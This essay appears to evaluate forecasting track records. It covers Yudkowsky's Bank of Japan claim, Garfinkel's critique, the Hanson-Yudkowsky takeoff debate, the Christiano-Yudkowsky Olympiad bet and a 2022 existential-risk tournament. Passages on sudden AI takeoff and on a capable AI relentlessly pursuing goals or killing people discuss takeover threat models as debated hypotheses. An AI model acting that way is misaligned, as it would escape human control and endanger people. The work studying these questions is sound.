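*Overcoming the Lost Decades* (Hausman and Wieland, 2015) confirms the figure of 2.3%, as growth from the last quarter of 2012 to the last quarter of 2013. It also gives average growth of −0.2% a year for 2008 to 2012, which may be the falling trend that Yudkowsky had in mind. But those five years include the financial crisis and the 2011 tsunami, and growth had averaged 1.1% a year from 1993 to 2007. The 2.3% is also measured from a low point, because Japan was in recession in late 2012. GDP then fell by 0.8% over the four quarters to the end of 2014.

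### What would have happened without the new policy

Comparing growth before and after 2013 cannot show what the policy did, because growth might have changed anyway. Hausman and Wieland tried to estimate how Japan would have done without Abe. Figures available in early 2014 put GDP growth at 1.45% in 2012 and 1.5% in 2013, so that comparison shows almost no effect. But professional forecasters had expected 2013 to be a worse year.

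| Baseline for 2013 | Growth without Abe's policies | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same growth as in 2012 | 1.45% | 0.05 points |
| Forecasters in October 2012 | 1.3% | 0.2 points |
| Forecasters in December 2012 | 0.6% | 0.9 points |
| Most pessimistic statistical model | −0.2% | 1.7 points |

Hausman and Wieland preferred the last two rows. In October the forecasters did not yet know about the recession, so their forecast was too high. By December they knew about it but expected Abe to win, so their forecast may already have included some of the benefit of his policies. Both points are reasonable, but the estimated effect varies more than eightfold between the October forecast and the pessimistic model.

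Abe had also increased government spending by about 1% of GDP, which could by itself explain a percentage point of growth. To separate the effect of monetary policy, Hausman and Wieland looked at household spending. It grew by 1.9% in 2013, when forecasters had expected 0.3%, even though the extra government spending had given households little money. They concluded that monetary policy had added up to one percentage point to growth.

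Their second paper weakened this argument. Cheaper borrowing should have helped people with mortgages more than renters, and the young more than the old, but spending followed much the same path in all these groups. By mid-2015, consumption was 0.6% lower than at the end of 2012. The consumption tax had risen from 5% to 8% in the meantime, which clearly reduced spending and makes the effect of monetary policy hard to isolate.

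Financial markets' reactions are cleaner evidence, because little else changes within a day. When the Bank announced its inflation target in January 2013, the yen rose and shares fell slightly. When Kuroda announced in April how he would reach the target, the yen lost 3.5% against the dollar and the broad share index rose by 2.7%. Investors evidently expected the policy to have some effect, but their reaction does not show how much the policy raised output.

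Sumner replied to Barnett that the policy had certainly raised real GDP for a time. Among other evidence, he pointed out that growth in Japan's working-age population had slowed sharply, so steady GDP growth was better than it looked. Figures in Hausman and Wieland's 2015 paper support him. From the end of 2012 to mid-2015, GDP grew by only 0.9% a year, but GDP per person aged 15 to 64 grew by 2.4%, compared with 1.8% in the United States and 1.1% in Germany. Some of this growth was recovery from the recession, and some came from people outside that age group who were still working.

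Sumner added that if Yudkowsky's evidence was too cursory, so was Barnett's, which showed only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. Sumner has a point, since the policy could have had an effect without causing a visible break in the graph, but Yudkowsky had claimed that there was such a break.

### Did the Bank follow the advice?

Some of Barnett's readers defended Yudkowsky in another way. They said that he and Sumner had wanted the Bank to create enough money to produce inflation, and that since inflation hardly rose, the Bank never carried out their policy. On this view, Yudkowsky's forecast was conditional and its condition was never met, so he should have marked it "untested" instead of "correct". His forecast resembles the one about the imaginary regulator that got only twenty of the forty inspectors it needed.

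But by early 2015 the Bank had increased the monetary base from 25% of GDP to 57%. Sayuri Shirai, a former member of its policy board, says in Jiji Press' *BOJ's Unorthodox Easing "Hit Limit" in 2015* (2026) that the policy reached its limit around the second half of 2015, when its bond purchases had become so large that the government bond market was starting to collapse. If she is right, the Bank could not simply have bought more bonds.

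The Bank failed to convince people that inflation would reach 2%. In 2015, professional forecasters still expected it to average only about 1.45% over the next ten years. Hausman and Wieland had estimated in 2014 that real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) would fall twice as far if people fully believed in the target. Kuroda gave a similar explanation when he left office in 2023, blaming a long-standing assumption in Japan that prices and wages do not rise, according to ADBI's *Bank of Japan's unconventional monetary easing brings global recognition*.

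So the Bank followed part of the advice. But inflation is a risky test of whether it followed the advice at all. If any amount of new money that fails to cause inflation counts as too little, no result could refute the theory. Its supporters would need to say beforehand how much money, or what kind of promise, would count as a fair trial.

Barnett answered that even a partial change should have had a large effect if the old policy was costing trillions. From 2013 to 2017, Japan's nominal GDP grew by about 2% a year and its real GDP by about 1%. His argument is evidence against a large loss but not against a small one, because Japan's quarterly growth varies so much (its standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points) that a gain of 1% or 2% of GDP over several years would be invisible on a graph. If tight money had been holding GDP 10% below what Japan could produce, and the new policy had removed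 half of that shortfall in four years, growth would have been more than a percentage point higher each year. That is about twice its usual rate, and the change would have been easy to see.

### Three questions about Japan

The argument over whether Yudkowsky was right about Japan is about three things: whether the Bank's policy before 2013 was wrong, whether it cost trillions of dollars, and whether later events showed that it did.

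The policy probably was too tight. Barnett himself does not think the Bank was wrong to create more money, and Hausman and Wieland still believed in 2015, after two disappointing years, that the benefits of the new policy most likely exceeded its costs. However, one economist who commented on Barnett's post thought Japan's real problem was low productivity, which a central bank can do little about. The costs of the new policy may also still be growing. In December 2024, nine months after ending the stimulus, the Bank published a broad review of its past policies. Kihara (2024), in *BOJ bids final farewell to Kuroda's radical policy experiment*, reports that the Bank warned in the review that the strain on the bond market might last longer than expected. In Arab News' *Economists see BOJ's policy review as insufficient* (2024), critics say the Bank did not analyse such side effects adequately.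 With those reservations, the first question is close to settled in Yudkowsky's favour.

The size of the loss is still uncertain. The review estimated that large-scale easing had raised GDP by 1.3% to 1.8%, according to investingLive (2024). Haba, Izawa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Policy Effects since the Introduction of Quantitative and Qualitative Monetary Easing*, get the same range for the policy's average effect on the level of GDP from 2013 to mid-2023. They estimate that it also raised yearly inflation by an average of 0.5 to 0.7 points over that period. They took the Bank's model of the economy, set interest rates and expected inflation to the levels they thought likely without the policy, and compared the result with what had happened. The researchers all worked for the Bank, and their estimates depend on the levels they assumed.

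Another approach is to estimate the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce if it used its workers and machines fully. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that Japan was producing 0.9% less than it could in 2013. Hausman and Wieland put the shortfall at 4.5% to 10%, because they thought the IMF had mistaken a long slump for a loss of capacity. Japan's GDP was then about $5 trillion a year. If a better monetary policy could have prevented the whole shortfall, Japan was losing about $45 billion a year by the IMF's estimate, or $225 billion to $500 billion by Hausman and Wieland's.

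| Estimate | Share of GDP | Loss per year | Years to lose $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, output gap | 0.9% | $45 billion | 44 |
| Bank of Japan, effect of easing | 1.3% to 1.8% | $65–90 billion | 22 to 31 |
| Hausman and Wieland, output gap | 4.5% to 10% | $225–500 billion | 4 to 9 |

The higher estimates, which would justify "trillions", look doubtful now. One is based on the assumptions that normal unemployment is 2.5%, as in the 1980s, and that each percentage point above that lowers GDP by 6%, so unemployment of 4.0% in 2013 meant an output gap of 9%. By the same rule, the fall in unemployment to 3.3% by July 2015 should have added about 4% to output, on top of normal growth. GDP rose by only 2.2% between the end of 2012 and mid-2015.

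The Bank's own estimate may be too low for this purpose, because it measures a policy that people only half believed in. Doubling it would cut the time needed to lose $2 trillion to between 11 and 15 years, and Japan's deflation lasted about 15. A loss of trillions is possible, but only if every assumption is generous. Sumner, whose analysis Yudkowsky relied on, called the figure excessive.

Later events did not show that Yudkowsky was right about the trillions, because the break in the trend of real GDP that he cited as evidence did not occur. The economist Brad DeLong, who also had high hopes for the policy, scored himself more strictly in 2015. In *What Does the Failure of the Situation to Develop Necessarily to Abenomics' Advantage Mean for Macroeconomics?*, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, he listed four results he had expected. Deflation had ended and asset prices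 had risen, but inflation had not reached its target and there had been no strong recovery.

### Why the example matters for AI

In his chapter, Yudkowsky also discusses AI alignment, the study of how to give AI systems goals that remain safe as the systems become more capable. Almost no academics worked on it before 2015, and he asks whether he should have inferred from this that there was nothing useful to do. If a central bank can make a mistake that costs trillions and an amateur can see it, then neglect by universities or governments is a poor reason to think a danger is imaginary.

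Yudkowsky's defenders say that his argument about incentives doesn't depend on the Japan example, which only illustrated it. Barnett agreed that most of the book's main claims survive. But he thought Yudkowsky had probably searched his memory for a clear case of knowing better than the experts. If that case is partly wrong, readers should lower their estimate of how often he does know better. Yudkowsky called the example "cherry-picked", which strengthens Barnett's point.

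The argument about incentives is also of little use for forecasting by itself. If neither competence nor incompetence would be a surprise, the forecast probability of each is close to 50%. Someone who expects governments to mishandle AI needs further evidence about those governments.

Even a complete success in Japan would have been weak evidence of Yudkowsky's judgment. Suppose an outsider with a talent for judging experts picks the right side 80% of the time, and one without it does so 50% of the time. One correct choice would then favour talent by only 1.6 to 1. Japan was also an easy test, as Yudkowsky recognised, because governments tend to try only the most respectable of a critic's ideas. One of his readers imagined a critic with 50 proposals. Governments adopt ten and eight of those work, but 30 of the other 40 are obviously stupid and nobody ever tries them.

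While writing the chapter, Yudkowsky found that Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank too, so he had sided with one group of experts against another, as most people must when specialists disagree about AI. He seems to have chosen well, but another of Barnett's readers pointed out that he then judged the policy by the wrong measure. Yudkowsky looked for proof in real GDP, but Sumner wants central banks to target nominal GDP, which did start to grow faster after 2013.

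Optimists about institutions can also cite the episode, because an elected government eventually made the Bank change its policy. That correction came about fifteen years after Krugman published his criticism in 1998.

In a later chapter of the book, *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky warns that sloppy thinkers will see failing institutions everywhere, whether or not they are failing. The Bank of Japan probably was failing, but he was wrong to treat the growth figures as confirmation.

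## The records of Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

Yudkowsky's opinion of the Bank of Japan matters mainly because, by 2022, many people relied on his opinion of AI. In April of that year he published an essay arguing that AI was almost certain to kill everyone and that the most humanity could hope for was to "die with dignity". He had probably spent more time on the danger than anyone else, so readers who could not assess his arguments had some reason to trust his conclusion.

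In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that people should give Yudkowsky's views on AI risk no more weight than those of any other clever person who had long studied the subject. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at a few per cent, which he called extremely high. But he thought that exaggerated estimates would draw effort away from other dangers, and that newcomers who deferred to Yudkowsky often didn't know how much other researchers disagreed with him.

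### Garfinkel's six examples

Garfinkel collected six cases in which he thought Yudkowsky had been wrong or far too confident.

| Yudkowsky's position | What happened | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|
| 1999: nanotechnology will arrive by 2010 and probably destroy humanity | It did not arrive | The date can, the extinction cannot |
| 2001: his team's AI will surpass humans between 2005 and 2020 | It did not | Yes |
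| 2008: a small team with little computing power will set off a sudden takeoff | No such takeoff so far | Partly |
| Early 2010s: the chance of doom is around 50% | Still open | No |
| 2016: a theorem about rational choice supports the case for AI risk | Critics dispute the argument | No |
| Later: no public reckoning with these mistakes | Defenders dispute the charge | It is not a forecast |

Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the claim about nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. He guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought somebody was virtually certain to misuse it, so he saw building a superhuman AI first as the best hope. The date was wrong, but nobody can score his prediction of extinction because it was conditional on the technology arriving. Garfinkel included this old example because it resembles Yudkowsky's present view of AI and because Yudkowsky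 had built his career on it. As Garfinkel understands it, the fear of nanotechnology was much of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI.

The institute set out to build the AI itself. Garfinkel's impression is that Yudkowsky played a key part in its work on Flare, a programming language that, according to its documentation, would solve problems no other language realistically could. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected the AI to surpass humans "probably around 2008 or 2010". This forecast is the clearest failure of the six, because he gave a range of dates and all of them have passed. If he was 90% sure of the range, his Brier penalty is 0.81.

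The takeoff claim comes from Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which needs separate treatment. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, and Garfinkel objects that the arguments published by then could not justify such a high figure. Those arguments usually assumed a sudden takeoff, which many researchers have since come to doubt. One of Garfinkel's readers replied that the arguments hold for a takeoff lasting anywhere from a week to ten years.

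John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem shows that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways will choose as if maximising the expected value of some quantity. Yudkowsky used it to suggest that a very capable AI would pursue its goals relentlessly. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that any behaviour maximises some quantity, so the theorem rules out very little. Garfinkel found the objection convincing but did not know how many other researchers did.

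Finally, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these failures into account. Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote before 2003, but Garfinkel answered that in doing so Yudkowsky had explained why he was slow to see the danger of AI, not why his forecasts had failed.

Garfinkel called his own examples "cherry-picked". He said a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better, and he gave himself about a 50% chance of having to correct something. Without knowing how many bold claims Yudkowsky made, we can't infer much from two clear failures. A perfectly calibrated person who made 20 claims with 90% confidence would get two wrong on average, but if they had made only two claims, the chance of both being wrong would be 1%.

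Garfinkel later explained that he had tried to cover the main belief behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career. This is a better rule for choosing examples, because someone could apply it without knowing how the beliefs turned out, and it leaves only a handful to choose from. It still doesn't remove the problem, because Garfinkel had already noticed the pattern when he chose the rule. The two clear failures also both date from Yudkowsky's youth, within about two years of each other, so they are hardly independent. The list also omits at least one failure. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, has pointed out that Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists would be proved wrong about the Higgs boson.

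### Original thinkers and reliable probabilities

Richard Ngo thought Garfinkel's method was unfair to pioneers. He wrote that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that most people with no failures on their record have never made a large claim. Garfinkel replied that Ngo was conflating whether Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker, which Garfinkel did not dispute, with whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. Ngo's argument is a good reason to read Yudkowsky, but it doesn't support an estimate of 99% over one of 5%.

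Yudkowsky's defenders can also cite a large success, his early judgment that AI would matter enormously, which few others shared at the time. He claims it has held up better than the early views of most effective altruists, a community that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. Ngo observed that the community had since moved strongly in Yudkowsky's direction, and considered that better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. Yudkowsky deserves credit for the early judgment. The community's change of mind is weaker evidence, because many of its members had been reading Yudkowsky, and because people can agree that AI is important and dangerous while differing greatly on how likely it is to kill everyone.

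Other critics said that a track record requires numerical forecasts with resolution criteria, so Yudkowsky had none. One of his defenders pointed out that one of these critics had then recommended Garfinkel's post, although most of the failures in it have no numbers either. The defender was right to ask for the same standard for Yudkowsky's successes and failures. If only numerical forecasts with resolution criteria count, he has almost no record, good or bad. If looser forecasts count too, his record includes both his early judgment about AI and his failed dates.

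Ngo also doubted that the exact probability matters much to anyone deciding what to do, because even if Yudkowsky's probabilities are twice as high as they should be, that seldom changes which projects deserve money. Shah disagreed, giving the example of work to prevent extinction from a pandemic. Such work is useful only if AI doesn't kill everyone first. Someone who puts the chance of doom from AI at 50% should therefore halve the value of the work, while someone who puts the chance at 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, should divide the value by 10,000.

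Ngo answered that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's probabilities directly. He would divide his resources among a few coherent views of the world, including Yudkowsky's corrected for overconfidence, and use each share according to its view. Shah replied that the size of the shares would still matter, since cutting one from 50% to 30% would redirect a fifth of the resources. Ngo's scheme is a sensible way to use an original thinker whose probabilities are unreliable. But anyone who follows it has accepted Garfinkel's main point, because they have already stopped deferring to Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

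### The 2008 takeoff debate, claim by claim

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and again in person in June 2011. MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Yudkowsky expected an AI that could rewrite its own program. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, and within weeks or hours it would be far more intelligent than anything else on earth, a process he called "FOOM". He pictured a small team with a few deep insights building "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson agreed that intelligent machines would make the economy grow much faster, but he expected many firms and machines to improve together by trading parts and ideas, so that no single project would get far ahead of the others.

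Nobody can settle the main question until something like a takeoff happens or AI becomes very advanced without one. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) scores the smaller claims that already had evidence, by considering whether that evidence would have surprised a follower of Yudkowsky or a follower of Hanson more. The table adds a judgment of how precise each claim was.

| Yudkowsky's side of the claim | Who did better by 2023 | Precise enough to score? |
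|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky | Fairly |
| AI will come before computer copies of human brains | Yudkowsky, so far | Yes |
| AIs will find it hard to share what they have learned | Hanson | Fairly |
| Improvements to one AI project will seldom help others | Hanson | Fairly |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Partly |
| AI can do without most human knowledge | Unclear | No |
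| A few insights will be enough for human-level AI | Unclear | No |
| One AI will outgrow the rest of the world in weeks | Open | Yes, if it happens |

Cyc was a project to build an AI by typing in millions of facts about the world and letting a program reason from them. Hanson admired its size. Yudkowsky said it understood almost nothing, since its "facts" were only English words joined together. Today's leading systems don't use it. Yudkowsky was also right to expect AI before "emulations", which are detailed scans of human brains running on computers. This counts only a little in his favor, because Hanson had thought emulations only slightly more likely to come first. If Hanson gave AI a 45% chance of arriving first and Yudkowsky gave it 80%, the likelihood ratio is about 1.8 in Yudkowsky's favor.

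Hanson did better on how AI would develop as an industry. In 2008 every research group had its own design, and Yudkowsky inferred that one AI would struggle to use what another had learned. Hanson replied that new technologies always begin in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on a few. Most leading systems now use one design, the transformer, so a better way of training it can help with language, speech and images. Researchers also routinely adapt networks trained on one task to do another.

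Yudkowsky estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind roughly as intelligent as a person. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used to train AI systems doubled about every six months, and most of the progress depended on that growth. He later said that researchers need so much computing because of their own limitations, not because of a basic fact of computer science. That could be true, but it replaces his forecast about what small teams would do, which the basement scenario depended on, with a claim about what a cleverer researcher could do.

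On the clearer claims alone, Hanson wins three to two. The margin is smaller than it looks, because the claims about sharing knowledge and sharing improvements are nearly the same test, since both depend on whether designs converge. The score also depends on how much weight each claim gets. The 2023 essay puts Hanson slightly ahead and gives the claim about computing more weight than the one about Cyc. That weighting is reasonable in a debate about how suddenly a small team could pull ahead.

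In November 2021 Yudkowsky said that his forecasts had done better than Hanson's, and his main evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind released in 2017. It learned the game without studying any human play and reached a superhuman level in three days. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that the program had discarded centuries of human knowledge about the game and played better as a result, whereas Hanson had thought that such knowledge would be a barrier to rapid progress. Hanson replied that he had always expected simple tools to do very well at narrow tasks, and that one more such tool was little evidence about an AI that could run a whole economy.

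Yudkowsky also admitted that he would have lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, because it was more extreme than he had expected. An event that surprises both sides can still favour one of them. If Yudkowsky had given this one a 10% chance and Hanson 2%, it would favour Yudkowsky by 5 to 1. But neither man wrote down a number, so the size of Yudkowsky's advantage depends on what he now thinks each of them would have said.

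Language models are evidence for both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views. Companies train them on a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's belief that an AI would need humanity's accumulated knowledge. But one fairly simple design handles a very wide range of subjects, whereas Hanson had expected AI to need many specialised parts. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he had argued for the simple design in 2008, using the example that humans have no special brain region for designing cars. The 2023 essay reports that a search of the book didn't find this argument. Yudkowsky did say that an AI with human ability in one difficult job would be able to learn many others, but that isn't a claim about simplicity. Many of Tetlock's experts also remembered their forecasts as better than they were.

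The scoring leaves out a weakness in Hanson's record. In 2017 he repeated his estimate that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI might take centuries. Because the estimate was conditional, he can say that the rate changed, but anyone who used it to plan for the 2020s would still have prepared badly.

One reader of the 2023 essay wrote that if people still argue about whether a prediction came true after its time has passed, it may have been astrology from the start. This criticism is unfair to the claims about Cyc and brain emulations, but it fits the disagreement over "a few insights". Yudkowsky put the number at about ten, or perhaps only one or two. Nobody said how big an insight had to be, so a supporter can call the progress from one language model to the next a simple idea used on a larger scale, and an opponent can call it a hundred small improvements.

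### A forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to avoid this problem in November 2021 by looking for something to bet on. Christiano expects AI to transform the world through fast but continuous growth, with weaker systems having large effects before stronger ones arrive. He offered to bet on almost any measurable quantity. Yudkowsky expects events to look fairly ordinary until shortly before the end, so he often had no forecast for the next few years that differed from Christiano's.

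The one clear disagreement they found was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best school pupils attempt six very hard problems. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded their positions:

- Christiano gave less than 8%, and Yudkowsky more than 16%, to an AI built before the contest winning gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025, under contest time limits.
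- Christiano gave less than 4% to an AI solving the "hardest problem" in one of those years. Yudkowsky gave no figure.

Nobody could know beforehand which problem would be hardest, so Christiano set a rule. Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In either of those cases, problem 3 would count instead.

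In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems had solved four of the six International Math Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold, though some solutions took up to three days. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems within the time limit, scoring 35 out of 42, the threshold for gold. Christiano had said in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money betting market, that he would concede if there was a credible announcement of this kind. He did, and the market resolved to "yes".

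The results favored Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem. Neither company's model solved problem 6 in 2025. In 2024 DeepMind's system solved problem 6, which only five of the human contestants managed, but under Christiano's rule problem 3 counted as the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The system did not solve problem 3.

If the stated limits are treated as exact probabilities, Yudkowsky gave the gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Yudkowsky therefore stood to gain much more credit than he could lose.

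Yudkowsky was closer, but neither man forecast the medal well. Yudkowsky's Brier penalty is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One reader of Christiano's post gave 30%, for a penalty of 0.49. Another reported betting the market down from 58% to 40%, and even the lower price would have scored 0.36. The market had few traders at that stage, so its price did not reflect the views of a large crowd, but these forecasts suggest that the right answer did not require either man's theory of intelligence.

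### From a medal to extinction

Before the result, Christiano wrote down how he would change his forecasts if an AI won gold. Very few people in this debate have committed themselves so clearly in advance. Christiano's probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3.

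But he also listed reasons not to read much into the medal. It tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and there was no trend in mathematical ability for him to extend. He expects gradual progress mainly in areas where many firms already invest heavily, and few had invested in proving theorems.

The way the medal was won also weakens the case for a sudden takeoff. DeepMind was one point short a year earlier, and then two large companies with enormous computing resources reached the same score within days of each other. Yudkowsky gave the better probability, but a win by a basement team would have been much stronger evidence for his theory. The result is more direct evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, because mathematics turned out to be easier for machines than Christiano had thought.

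The medal is even weaker evidence about extinction. If Yudkowsky put the risk at 99% and Christiano at 20%, to use illustrative figures, a reader who trusted them equally would average the two and get 59.5%. Doubling the weight on Yudkowsky because of the medal would raise that estimate to 73%. One of Christiano's readers thought doubling was far too much, since both men had spent little time on the medal question, and suggested a ratio of about 1.05, which would raise the estimate to 60.5%.

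Christiano first wrote that a win for Yudkowsky should double the weight readers give his views, but he later moved the remark to a footnote and agreed that readers might reasonably not change their weights much. The smaller change seems closer to right, because a person can be right about how quickly machines learn to solve contest problems and wrong about whether they will try to kill people, and nothing in the forecast connected the two.

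Even at the full ratio of 2, Yudkowsky would need five independent wins in a row for the evidence to favour him by more than 20 to 1. Christiano said he wanted more bets, but he and Yudkowsky could find no other clean disagreement that would be settled in time.

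## The 2022 existential risk tournament and other group forecasts of AI progress

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock and Karger, asked 169 people dozens of questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half the participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in these dangers. The institute called the event the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament because participants competed to persuade one another as well as to be right.

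### How the tournament worked

Each participant first forecast alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups, and later brought them together to argue. Teams wrote up the main arguments on each side. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 or 2030. Questions extending to 2100 would resolve too late for such prizes, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues had proposed and which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. They also rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

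Rose Hadshar and the institute give the median forecasts on AI. Here, a "catastrophe" is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any fall in population to below 5,000.

| Risk from AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
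| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of discussion changed few minds. The two groups disagreed most about the risk from AI and least about the risk from nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

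Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer the unflattering explanation that people may look harder for evidence that confirms their beliefs when no result will come soon enough to prove them wrong. This would fit the finding that participants who saw AI as very dangerous made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. Some participants gave more ordinary reasons. One recalled that his teammates were mostly anonymous usernames and that their feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the question.

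The experts who finished were probably not typical of their fields. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists worry about AI more than most people, so a random sample of specialists might have given a figure below 3%.

The superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than the experts, and in both groups the people who best predicted others' answers also gave lower risks. This seems to support the superforecasters, but Hadshar notes that their lead came from predicting other superforecasters, who are a small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers.

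Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute surveyed the public, people who gave their answers as odds (such as "1 in 10,000") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. The effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, as one of the institute's staff suggested, because they had either considered the subject before or had more practice with probabilities. A critic replied that even a much weaker effect could change the estimates by a factor of a thousand.

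### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, covering biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to four AI results. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

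| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts' probability for the Olympiad result was close to Christiano's 8%. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4 for each of the four results. Multiplying these ratios favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but that treats the results as independent, and the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them. The fair combined ratio is somewhere between the ratio for a single result and 65 to 1, and probably much nearer the former.

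The forecasters overestimated progress on climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were further off in both cases. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from technologies in their own field, which may explain why the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate.

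Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering on their own subjects were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a single participant's forecasts.

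Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". Even the median forecast did no better than extending the trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat "nothing changes". The experts in Tetlock's 2005 study had also done worse than the same kind of rule.

### Why "nothing changes" is hard to beat

Many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On such questions, even a well-informed forecaster can score only slightly better than the rule.

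Suppose a tournament asks about 20 independent events, each with a true chance of 5%. A perfect forecaster assigns 5% to each event, and the rule assigns 0%. There is a 36% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the rule has the better Brier score, zero against the forecaster's 0.0025. If one event happens, the forecaster has the better score, 0.0475 against 0.05. These are also their expected scores in the long run. A forecaster who assigns 10% to each event, twice the true chance, has an expected score of 0.05, the same as the rule's.

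The rule would be useless to a government deciding whether to prepare for any of the 20 events, because it treats them all as impossible. The logarithmic score that Tetlock and colleagues recommend for catastrophes would give it an infinite penalty if any of them happened.

The average over 38 questions also mixes AI, where a lot changed, with subjects where little did. A forecast of "nothing changes" must have done badly on the AI tests, where scores rose steeply, and well on nearly everything else. The average is therefore a poor guide to whom to trust about AI, because it comes mostly from other subjects.

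### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about extinction

People who think the risk from AI is low can cite the superforecasters' long record of accuracy, while those who think it is high can cite the 2.3% chance that the same superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether accuracy was correlated with either belief. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

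This result removes a reason for trusting one side over the other, but it isn't evidence that the two sides are equally likely to be right. There could also be a real correlation between skill and low estimates of risk that the data don't show, because 38 questions measure a person's skill poorly. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, but only a tenth of the variation in scores reflects skill and the rest is luck. The correlation in the data would then be about 0.3 × √0.1, or 0.09. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance. The one-tenth is a guess, but with so many questions about events that never happened, luck and caution probably explain much of the difference between participants.

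More questions of the same kind might not help. As a reader of the institute's announcement pointed out, the tournament's report found that the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 short-run indicators. If two people give nearly the same forecast for 2025, the likelihood ratio between them will be near 1, so the outcome will barely favor either forecaster, even if it surprises both.

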